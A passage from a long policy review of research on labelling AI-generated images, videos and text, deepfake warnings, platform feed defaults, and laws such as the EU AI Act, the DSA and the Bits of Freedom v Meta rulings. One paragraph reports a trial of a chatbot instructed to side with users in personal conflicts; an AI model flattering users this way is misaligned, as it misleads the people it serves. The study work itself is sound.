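Every post in those experiments was misleading, so disbelief was always the right response. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge news-style posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels helped a little with false claims illustrated by AI images. People correctly rejected 84.9% of these when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

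The labels also made people believe fewer of the true claims that came with AI images and more of the false claims that came with human-made ones, compared with a group that saw no labels. People seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it describes only the image.

Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a statistic called sensitivity, or d′:

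d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

Other experiments differ on how much a label affects belief in the claim. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labels on political news posts reduced belief even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images changed people's views of who or what had made the picture, but not whether they thought it was true. The Debrief, a science news site, describes a study in which an AI label on posts about science made misinformation more credible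 and correct information less so. The effect probably depends on the post's topic, so a platform that uses one label for everything would likely get uneven results.

### Influence that survives a warning

People can accept that a video is fake and still let it affect their judgement. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

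In the second experiment, people who watched the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14. Those who had first read that this particular video was a deepfake averaged 0.62, and a control group that couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine averaged −0.29. The deepfake therefore shifted opinion by 2.43 points without the warning and 0.91 points with it. The warning, which was much blunter than most platforms' labels, removed a little over 60% of the effect.

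Participants relied on the video even when they said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have treated the confession as a clue in a made-up story. The groups in that experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each.

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a similar result from two countries. Participants found doctored videos of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, but the videos still damaged the politicians' reputations. Adding an attack on the speaker's credibility does not seem to strengthen a warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this with a fake witness who accused someone else of a crime.

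Written arguments also stay persuasive when labelled as AI-generated. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points whatever the label, although most participants believed the one they saw.

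In a trial reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered moral trust in it (d = −0.18) and made it seem less objective (d = −0.11). But people who saw the warning were about as convinced they were in the right as those who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

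Chatbot users usually know that they are talking to software, so the plain banner gave them no new information. A label on a realistic video can give viewers new information, and the deepfake experiments suggest that it reduces the video's influence but doesn't eliminate it. A filter that hides the video prevents it from influencing the viewer at all, which is an argument for hiding the most harmful marked fakes instead of only labelling them.

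### Posts without a label

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested for implied authenticity among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs and six showed images generated or altered with AI. For one group, three of the six AI images, selected at random, were labeled "AI-generated". A second group saw the label "Misleading" instead, and a third saw no labels. Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

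Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by just under 0.3 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much. The rise was significant for real photographs, but about half as large and not significant for unlabelled AI images. The extra trust may have gone mainly to real photographs, but the sample was too small to show whether the two rises differed.

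Some extra trust in unlabelled images is reasonable. In the group without labels, half of the images were AI-made. Once labels marked three of those, only three of the remaining nine images were AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled image was real rose from 50% to 67%. People's ratings rose by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The ratings are not strict probabilities, and participants didn't know how many AI images the researchers had left unlabelled, but the average rise was still much smaller than the labels justified. The harm comes from extra trust in the unlabelled AI images.

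The wider evidence on implied authenticity is mixed. The experiments with 11,044 people also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this. Fact-check warnings had a similar side effect in a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, where warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings more believable. This increase was about a third the size of the drop in belief that the warnings caused. Adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the side effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that a "Human-made" label might do the same for AI labelling.

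Without labels, viewers have little to help them tell whether AI altered a post. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people which LinkedIn-style posts AI had reworked. Participants were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume that a human had written the post. The implied authenticity of unlabeled posts would strengthen that assumption.

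Pictures are no easier to judge. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Responses were the same for both kinds of face but changed with the label. People who respond this way have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, whether it marks a real photograph as AI-generated or a fake as human-made.

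General warnings about AI can make people doubt genuine content. Clark and Lewandowsky also showed some participants a real video of the confession, and a general notice that deepfakes exist cut the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. A platform that fills its app with reminders about AI could have the same effect. A single label probably does not, since Wang and colleagues found that their label did not change people's general concern about misinformation online.

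### People who say they used AI

People lose others' trust when they disclose that they used AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed using AI (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Gentler wording, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the loss.

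Schilke and Reimann report that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. A platform therefore can't prevent the loss by requiring everyone to disclose. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

A label applied by the platform resembles that kind of exposure if viewers can tell who added it, which would give creators who expect detection another reason to disclose first. This inference comes from experiments about professors, designers and job applicants, and viewers may care less whether a stranger in their feed used AI. Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the person who posted the image.

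Labels also seem to reduce engagement. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2026) compared TikTok posts with and without AI disclosures, using 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts (Science Says, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*). Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts (Sherlock Communications, *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*). Creators who disclose may differ from those who don't, but the researchers also ran eight preregistered experiments. The 2025 audit that found no such gap on TikTok covered far fewer posts and could easily have missed a 7% difference.

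The size of the loss depends on the content. Sherlock Communications reports another study in which people reacted more negatively when AI seemed to have done most of the creative work. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* suggests that the loss may be greatest for content that relies on authenticity or emotion. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels led people to avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. Meta's "AI info" label could have this effect because it covers both fully generated images and ones that AI only edited.

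A loss of 7% is small compared with the 78% of potential views that the same post would lose if a filter in a menu were on by default. Labels alone therefore give creators much less reason to hide AI use.

Creators might benefit from having a visible record of their past disclosures. LeeYouk built a prototype feed that shows how a person has disclosed AI use before, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. The viewers used these histories to judge whether an uploader was trustworthy, but approving of someone's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. A creator could therefore gain a reputation for honesty without making each post more believable.

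### The platform itself

People want platforms to label AI content, but they doubt that the labels are accurate. Among those who saw labels in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real social media and 13.5% did not. Most expected even rare mistakes to make users lose trust in a labelling system. Missing labels on AI images were the worse mistake for 33.6%, and wrong labels on human-made images were worse for 17.4%, while 47.5% thought the two equally bad.

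Accurate labels may not be enough to win people's trust. In one group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, and 48.9% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled as AI. The questions may have prompted these answers by suggesting that such errors existed. These answers are also opinions about trust, and the study did not measure whether anyone used a platform less after seeing a mistake.

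People's behaviour may change less than their opinions. Adena and colleagues found that average demand for a news outlet's newsletter changed little when the outlet's article carried an AI image, labelled or not. LeeYouk cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures of AI use reduced subscriptions and reported trust in news, although participants had said they preferred detail.

The default can affect trust in the platform separately from the labels. In Ofcom's sign-up trial, pre-selecting "All content types" made people slightly less likely to think that the platform had their best interests in mind. A filter-on default might improve that impression among people who dislike AI content and worsen it among those who feel the platform has decided for them. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied an AI filter's default and measured trust in the platform.

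### What to expect under each default

The experiments tested labels in single sessions, mostly on posts the researchers had selected. The table separates the predictions these experiments support directly from those that need further reasoning.

| Default | Predicted effect on trust | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on for everyone | People believe labelled posts slightly less, including some true ones | Tested |
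| Labels on for everyone | People trust unlabelled posts slightly more | Tested, with mixed results |
| Labels on for everyone, with half of AI posts labelled | A reader who takes every unlabelled post as genuine is wrong one time in nine | Calculated from the invented feed |
| Labels off until the user turns them on | Labels reach mostly people who are already wary | Inferred |
| Filter on | People see fewer labelled examples and may trust the rest of the feed more | Inferred |

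The one-in-nine figure comes from the feed of 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-made. If the platform labels 100 of those, 900 posts have no label and 100 of these are AI-made, or 11%. The general formula is:

AI share of unlabelled posts = AI share × (1 − coverage) ÷ (1 − AI share × coverage)

If a fifth of posts are AI-made and none are labelled, a reader who takes every post as genuine will be wrong one time in five. Labelling half the AI posts would nearly halve the error rate on unlabelled posts, and labelling 80% would cut it below 5%. If half the feed were AI-made and half of those posts were labelled, a third of the unlabelled posts would be AI-made, and readers could infer little from a missing label.

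The calculation assumes that readers see every label. If they notice only 40 of the 100, as in the earlier estimate for someone scrolling, 960 posts will appear unlabelled and 160 of them will be AI-made. A reader who assumes that those 960 posts are human-made will be wrong one time in six. The 100 unlabelled AI posts probably also include a larger share of harmful fakes than the 100 labelled ones, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to remove provenance signals and leave the AI switch off.

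If labels appear only for people who turn them on, most users will never see one. Bluesky already handles labels from outside services this way, and a reasonable guess is that 2% of users would turn on a setting in a menu. They would probably be people who already look out for AI content. In the German experiment, older people and people with weaker internet skills were more likely to believe AI images. The labels seemed to work about as well for these groups as for anyone else, but they may be the least likely to look for the setting. Everyone who left the setting off would read a feed in which one post in five was AI-made, with no labels.

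That default has an advantage for creators. If 2% of viewers see a label and give 7% fewer likes, the post loses about 0.1% of its likes overall, so creators have little reason to hide AI use. The platform can still collect their disclosures and use them for a filter.

Turning the filter on by default leaves unlabelled posts about as likely to be AI-made as before. Once the filter has swapped 80 labelled AI posts for human-made ones, the invented feed has 980 unlabelled posts, 100 of them AI-made, or about one in ten. But people who know the filter is on may assume it has removed every AI-made post, and so trust the remaining posts more than they would in a feed with labels alone. This effect should be strongest among people who accepted the filter on a sign-up screen. People who have never heard of the filter have no reason to trust the posts more because of it.

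The filter also removes examples that might teach people to recognize AI content. This may matter less than it seems. Mitrevska and colleagues cite a study in which training people to spot flaws in AI-generated faces barely improved their accuracy, although LeeYouk cites a review in which some kinds of training did help.

A platform could cover AI content instead of removing it, which would keep reminding people that their feed contains it. LeeYouk's prototype has a mode that blurs the AI-made parts of a picture and shows the creator's explanation on top, and viewers can choose to reveal the blurred parts. The mode depends on creators marking those parts honestly, and a test with 15 viewers is too small to show how it would affect trust in the rest of a feed.

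## Which defaults the law already fixes

Laws now take some of these decisions away from platforms. The EU, China, California and India require marks or labels on at least some AI content, and the EU also limits what a platform may do with a user's choice of feed. None of the laws below settles whether an AI filter is on or off by default for adults.

| Law | Mark in the file | Label that viewers see | Feed or filter |
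|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Required from makers of AI tools | Required from professional users, for deepfakes and some text | Not covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not covered | A listed option for the largest platforms | Choice of feed must be easy to reach and must last |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not covered | Not covered | Adults must get a choice about some harmful content, but not about AI content |
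| China, labelling measures of 2025 | Required | Required | Separate rules let users refuse personalised feeds |
| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Required | The user's choice when making content; platforms must show provenance from 2027 | Not covered |
| India, IT rules as amended in 2026 | Required where feasible | Required | Not covered |

### The AI Act: a wide marking duty and a narrow labelling duty

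Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI tools to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text those tools produce, and to make sure people have a way to check for the marks. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, must tell viewers when an image, audio clip or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

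Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a platform that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer. TikTok therefore has no duty under the AI Act to label someone else's AI video, although the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people recognise AI content. A platform with its own generator is the provider of that tool, so Meta must mark the images its generator makes.

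Providers have to mark almost all synthetic content, except routine edits such as colour correction or red-eye removal. Deployers only have to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The guidelines interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the flood clip is a deepfake even if the street is invented. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, but it would still carry a mark that a filter could read. Platforms could therefore filter more content than the Act requires deployers to label.

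People who use AI privately have no duty to label anything. The guidelines apply this exemption even to deepfakes that someone posts on social media in a personal capacity. According to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines denied the exemption to deepfakes that a person made publicly available. In the final text, the exemption depends on whether the person regularly earns money from the activity or otherwise acts professionally. The AI Act therefore doesn't require a label if a student posts the flood clip as a prank, but it does if the account posting it earns a regular income from such clips. Viewers usually can't tell which kind of account they are looking at, so the absence of a label tells them little. Meta's December rule is wider because it covers every creator.

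Where the duty applies, the guidelines rule out labels that people can easily miss, such as a notice "hidden under layers of menu options", and viewers must be able to perceive the label without taking any special step. Instagram has put the label for AI-edited posts in a menu since 2024. The guidelines let creators rely on a platform's labelling tool only if it produces a clear disclosure, so a company that posts a seriously altered video on Instagram and relies on the platform's switch could break the law, even though it doesn't control where the label appears. A notice inside the video itself would be safer. The label must also be there the first time each person sees the post.

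Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office covers some cases, including AI systems built into the largest platforms.

Tools already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Both 2026 upload tests described earlier took place before that deadline, so new files may carry readable signals more often than the test files did. Coverage may not rise as much, because the AI Act only encourages platforms to keep the signals, and in the September test the platforms removed most of them.

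A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with Article 50. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), it offers a common EU icon, or an equivalent, for visible labels and allows spoken disclaimers for audio. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google and Meta, which signed the section on marking. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from regulators. Neither the code nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

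### The Digital Services Act: labels as one option, feeds as a right

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to matters such as elections and public debate, and to act to reduce them. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on realistic fakes as one possible measure, along with an easy way for users to indicate such content. The provision covers fakes made with any tool, including videos spliced by hand. Because labels are only one option on the list, a large platform could decide against them if it dealt with the risk in another way.

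The DSA has stricter rules for feeds. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their decisions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways to rank posts, it must let users choose and change the option directly from the part of the app that shows the ranked posts. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option, such as a chronological feed, that doesn't rely on profiling (using a person's data to predict what will interest them). They may still make the profiled feed the default.

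### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In 2025 Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but people couldn't keep it as their default. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) reported that the option was behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to their messages. The apps also returned to Meta's own feed whenever people reopened them or moved to another section.

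Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. It won on 2 October. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, reports that the court found the option too hard to reach in several parts of the apps, contrary to Article 27, and treated the automatic reset as a "dark pattern" under Article 25.

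The court's reasoning about the reset is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone designing a filter. A user has to act on purpose to pick a feed without profiling. Tapping from one section to another isn't a decision to give up that choice, so the platform can't treat it as one. Having to choose again on every visit tires people out until they stop trying. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court also linked control over the feed to the freedom to gather information, which it considered essential to elections.

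The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when the user switches sections or reopens the app, and to make the option directly and easily accessible on the listed home pages and Reels sections. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months. It appealed and asked for more time, saying that Apple and Google had to approve new versions of its apps. On 28 October, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended enforcement until 31 December (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025). It accepted that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk. The election took place on 29 October, with the old design still in use.

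Dutch users can now stay on a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026). Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling, although around 4% of users did not get them until mid-March.

Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA one working day before the appeal hearing in January, though it still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), dated 10 March, therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. The judges held that the case remained urgent after the election because it concerned continuing harm to a fundamental right. They doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have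 reached the old limit after 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

Bits of Freedom also argued that a small downward arrow next to "For You" did not make it clear to Instagram users that another feed was available. The judges disagreed, because the arrow is a common sign for a drop-down menu.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law and does not re-examine the facts. Fabbri was still awaiting its ruling at the end of July 2026. For now the order applies only in the Netherlands, and the European Commission has not published its own interpretation of Article 27(3). Meta argues that the Commission and European regulators should decide the question, not national courts.

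The courts did not decide whether Meta may remove functions such as direct messages from the feed without profiling, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about that. They also did not change the default, so a Dutch user who does nothing still gets the profiled feed. If the earlier forecast for menu settings holds, the rulings will directly affect only a small minority of users, though the share could be higher because this option is now easier to find than most menu settings.

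### What EU law means for an AI filter

Article 27(3) may apply to AI filters because they change which posts a feed shows and in what order, though a court could treat a filter as an adjustment within one ranking option and not as a separate option. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) reads the first ruling strictly and advises platforms to put the control for choosing a ranking option on the screen where recommendations appear, not behind a menu or logo. TikTok's AI slider, three steps into the settings, would fail that test. The appeal ruling is more lenient about arrows and drop-down menus, but it concerned a control on the feed itself.

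DLA Piper thinks that online platforms of any size must now preserve a user's choice. On that reading, a filter that switches itself off after an app update would be hard to defend. The case is less clear for a control like Pinterest's "see fewer" option, whose effect may fade over time. The user's choice would then also disappear without their deciding to change it, but no court has ruled on a choice that wears off gradually.

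EU law leaves more room for the initial setting. Articles 25, 27 and 38 don't prevent a platform from turning an AI filter on for everyone or leaving it off. A platform that turned one on would probably have to explain it in its terms, since Article 27 covers the main factors in ranking and how users can influence them. It should also avoid overriding settings people have already picked, because the Amsterdam ruling protects deliberate choices. Someone who has never opened the menu hasn't made such a choice, which is why Meta's 2024 limit on political recommendations differs from its feed reset.

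Followed-account feeds also work as a crude AI filter. They leave out recommended posts, so they exclude AI videos from strangers whether or not the platform has marked them. They also exclude human-made recommendations, and they still show AI posts from accounts the person follows.

The EU goes further for children. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which protects minors on online platforms. They recommend private accounts by default and advise platforms not to encourage children to weaken their settings. Features that encourage long sessions, such as autoplay and push notifications, should be off by default. AI features such as chatbots should not start automatically either, but this covers tools a child might use, not AI videos in a feed. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them to judge compliance with Article 28.

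### The UK: a compulsory question, with the default left open

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to regulating a filter for adults. Section 15 requires the largest services to offer features that reduce certain content or warn about it. The duty covers content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and content that abuses people or incites hatred because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. AI-made content is not a separate category, so the duty would cover an AI video only if it fell into one of these categories.

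Services must also give registered adults the earliest possible opportunity to choose whether to keep or change the default for each feature. The Act allows that default to be on or off. In effect, this duty moves the setting from a menu to a screen that people see, where far more people chose the reduced setting in Ofcom's trials. A similar duty for AI content would therefore raise the use of filters even if platforms left them off by default.

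The duty is not yet enforceable. It applies only to services that Ofcom places in the top category of a public register, and Ofcom has postponed the register more than once. In 2025, Ofcom planned to publish it in July 2026 and then consult on the extra duties, which makes enforcement before 2027 unlikely.

### China, India and California

China requires the most labels. Since 1 September 2025, AI services have had to add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and metadata to the file. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and label a post as AI-made if the metadata shows that it is, as possibly AI-made if only the person posting has declared it, and as suspected AI-made if the platform merely detects traces of AI. These labels give viewers some idea of how certain the platform is, which a single "AI info" label can't. Under separate rules from 2022, recommendation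 services must let people switch off personalised recommendations or choose an option that ignores their personal characteristics. Neither set of rules requires a filter for AI content.

Under India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026, large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are AI-made, check the answers with technical tools and prominently label AI-made content. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that requirement. The EU, by contrast, lets hosting platforms decide whether to label other people's AI posts.

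California relies more on invisible marks. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large AI providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their tools make, and to offer a free detection tool. Providers only have to give users the option of adding a visible label. AB 853 postponed these duties from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027. These platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows established standards, let users inspect it and avoid knowingly removing it. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which only encourages platforms to keep such data. If the rule works, a clip that has passed through one app should be easier for the next one to recognise.

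AB 853 also requires new cameras, phones and other recording devices sold in California from 2028 to be able to embed provenance data in what they capture, with the feature on by default. The rule covers real recordings, so it won't directly help a platform find AI posts. It could help a photographer whose picture a platform has wrongly marked as AI-made, since the file would contain evidence that a camera took it.

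## Whether a platform may decide for its users

No law sets whether AI filters are on or off by default for adults, so each platform decides for millions of people who never asked it to. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued about when it is acceptable to decide for others in this way, mostly in debates about pensions, food and charity. Much of the debate goes back to *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended steering people towards better choices as long as the other options remain available and easy to choose.

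### Someone has to pick a setting

The argument for holding a platform responsible for its default has four steps:

1. Some setting must apply to people who do nothing.
2. Most of them will keep it.
3. The platform knows this when it picks the setting.
4. Anyone who picks a setting knowing what will follow is responsible for the result.

If this is right, a platform is as responsible for the AI videos people see when the filter is off by default as for the posts they miss when it is on, so leaving it off isn't neutral. *Choice without awareness* (2013), an article on the ethics of defaults, argues that those who misuse defaults should take responsibility for the mistakes consumers make as a result. But a platform can be responsible without being at fault, and none of this shows which default is better.

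A platform could avoid the decision by asking each user to choose. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies of defaults and found that active choice makes people think and protects them from a badly chosen default. However, it can leave people worse off if the subject is unfamiliar, technical or confusing, and AI content may be all of these. Someone asked "Do you want less AI content?" has to guess whether that includes a friend's retouched photo and how much AI content the platform can detect.

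Answering a single question takes each user little time. If an answer takes five seconds, 100 million users spend about 139,000 hours on it in total, but each loses less time than one short video takes. If the platform also asks about politics, violence, gambling adverts and everything else, answering takes longer, and people will start to tap whatever makes the screen go away.

Asking can also steer people. Lemken describes a study of bus passengers who could pay a little extra to offset their carbon emissions. Of those who could ignore the option, 17.7% paid, compared with 26.5% of those who had to answer yes or no. The researchers had intended the compulsory question to make refusing feel uncomfortable. A compulsory question about AI content might similarly suggest something is wrong with the content.

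Even a platform that asks users to choose needs a setting for people who never answer. Active choice reduces the number of people the platform decides for, but the four steps still apply to those who don't answer.

A platform could also fairly argue that users who know about a setting and leave it alone are responsible for what they see. But in Ofcom's trial, hardly anyone checked a setting behind an icon unless reminded, so most users of a buried filter probably haven't decided how to set it.

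### What users would choose for themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off as judged by themselves. In their earlier work, they suggested rules of thumb for meeting this test, such as picking the option that most people would choose if they had to choose, or the one that the fewest people would opt out of.

Both rules can work when a platform asks users to choose at sign-up. In Ofcom's trials with adults, both rules favoured showing sensitive content by default, because most people rejected the setting that reduced it, whether or not it was pre-selected. Counting opt-outs doesn't help with a setting in a menu, because nearly everyone would probably keep whichever default they were given.

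In *Rethinking Nudge*, the legal scholars Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) contrast "mimicking" defaults, which copy what people would choose, with "sticky" defaults, which policymakers use to promote goals such as organ donation and retirement saving. A platform could intend its AI filter as a mimicking default and still end up with a sticky one. If the control is hard to find, people who want a different setting will stay on the default.

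A deeper objection is that what people say they want depends partly on the default they already have. Lemken cites a study in which parents had to phone if they didn't want the default lunch menu for their children. When the default was the unhealthy menu, every parent kept it. When researchers made the healthy menu the default, 98% kept it. Counting opt-outs would suggest that nearly all parents wanted whichever menu was the default, which can't be true of both menus.

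Lemken adds that long exposure to a default can change tastes, and that people tend to justify their choices after making them. People surveyed will therefore tend to favour whatever they are used to. If one platform recommends AI videos for two years and another hides them, some of the first platform's users will come to like them and many of the second's won't miss them. Either platform could then cite a survey of its own users to defend its default.

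This objection is weaker where people's views are firm. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment in which people filled in forms about their end-of-life medical care. Their general preference for comfort was too firm for the default to affect, but defaults did influence their decisions on specific treatments such as CPR and dialysis. Views about AI content may be firm in some areas, such as faked news footage, and less firm in others, such as animated cats.

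A platform can find out whether users have a stable preference by asking new users to choose with nothing pre-selected, and by varying the order and wording of the options. If the answers stay much the same, the platform can set its default to match them. If the answers change a lot with the order and wording, it can't honestly claim that its default gives users what they want, and it needs some other justification, such as preventing harm.

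Any single default will be wrong for some people, but personalised defaults can reduce how many. In one study that Lemken reviewed, 60% of people accepted a default investment option matched to their age, compared with 42% who accepted a general one. A platform could turn the filter on only for users who keep marking AI videos as "not interested", but it would have to profile its users to do so. People would also find it harder to notice and discuss a setting that varied between users.

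### Whether announcing a default makes it acceptable

Some critics object to how defaults work, even when the outcome is good. In 2010 Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that steering people by exploiting flaws in how they decide reduces their control over their own deliberation, even if every option stays available. The philosopher Luc Bovens had argued a year earlier that such techniques tend to work best when people don't notice them. If he was right, a platform that tells users about a default may make it less effective.

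The usual defense of platforms setting defaults for their users is that users can change a default and the platform can announce it. This defense depends heavily on the announcement, because being able to change a setting is little use to people who don't know it exists.

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports experiments on telling people how a default is meant to influence them. In one, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 decisions about which of their details to share with whom. They shared an average of 6.4 items when the network shared everything by default, and 4.8 when it shared nothing by default. Telling them in advance about the default's intended influence made no detectable difference.

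In one experiment, researchers offered free hot chocolate to 210 people, some of whom saw a sign explaining the default and its purpose. Of those who saw the sign, 90% took whipped cream when it was included unless they refused, and 2% took it when they had to ask. Across four of the other experiments, the default effect was d = 1.29 when people were told about the default and d = 1.16 when they weren't, which is not a reliable difference.

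In a study by Steffel and colleagues, a landlord's selfish motive did not weaken the effect of a default. The researchers asked 817 adults to imagine choosing energy-saving fittings for a flat. Some read that the landlord wanted to help the environment, and others that he wanted a tax break. People chose about 11 of the 14 fittings when these were already included, and between five and six when they had to add them themselves. Explaining the default before people chose did not shrink this gap, whatever the landlord's motive.

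The announcement did improve people's opinion of the landlord. On a seven-point scale, they rated his conduct 4.98 if he explained the default before they chose and 4.42 if he explained it afterwards. They were also more willing to deal with him again.

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would donate to a fund that buys and destroys carbon permits. Students gave an average of €1.82 when the screen suggested no amount and €2.95 when a button suggested €8. Some groups also read that the suggestion might influence them, that it was there to encourage higher donations, or both. None of these messages significantly changed the effect, but with only about 43 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop. Few students gave exactly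 €8, so the suggestion seems to have worked mainly by raising the amounts other students chose. The starting position of a slider for AI content could similarly shift the settings users choose.

Later work supports this. *Nudging*, an experiment with 623 people, found that more of them followed a default when the researchers announced it, although the effect differed between fast and slow deciders. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests this happens because volunteering the information can make whoever set the default more persuasive. *Transparent by choice* reports that announcements also increased compliance with digital defaults, a category that includes cookie settings. Bruns and Yavor Paunov concluded in a systematic review that open nudges work as well as hidden ones.

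Researchers disagree about what it means when people keep following a nudge after learning how it works. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, argue that these people evidently don't object to the choice. Steffel and colleagues think that people don't know how to resist, because a default leads them to think first of reasons to keep it, and a warning doesn't change that.

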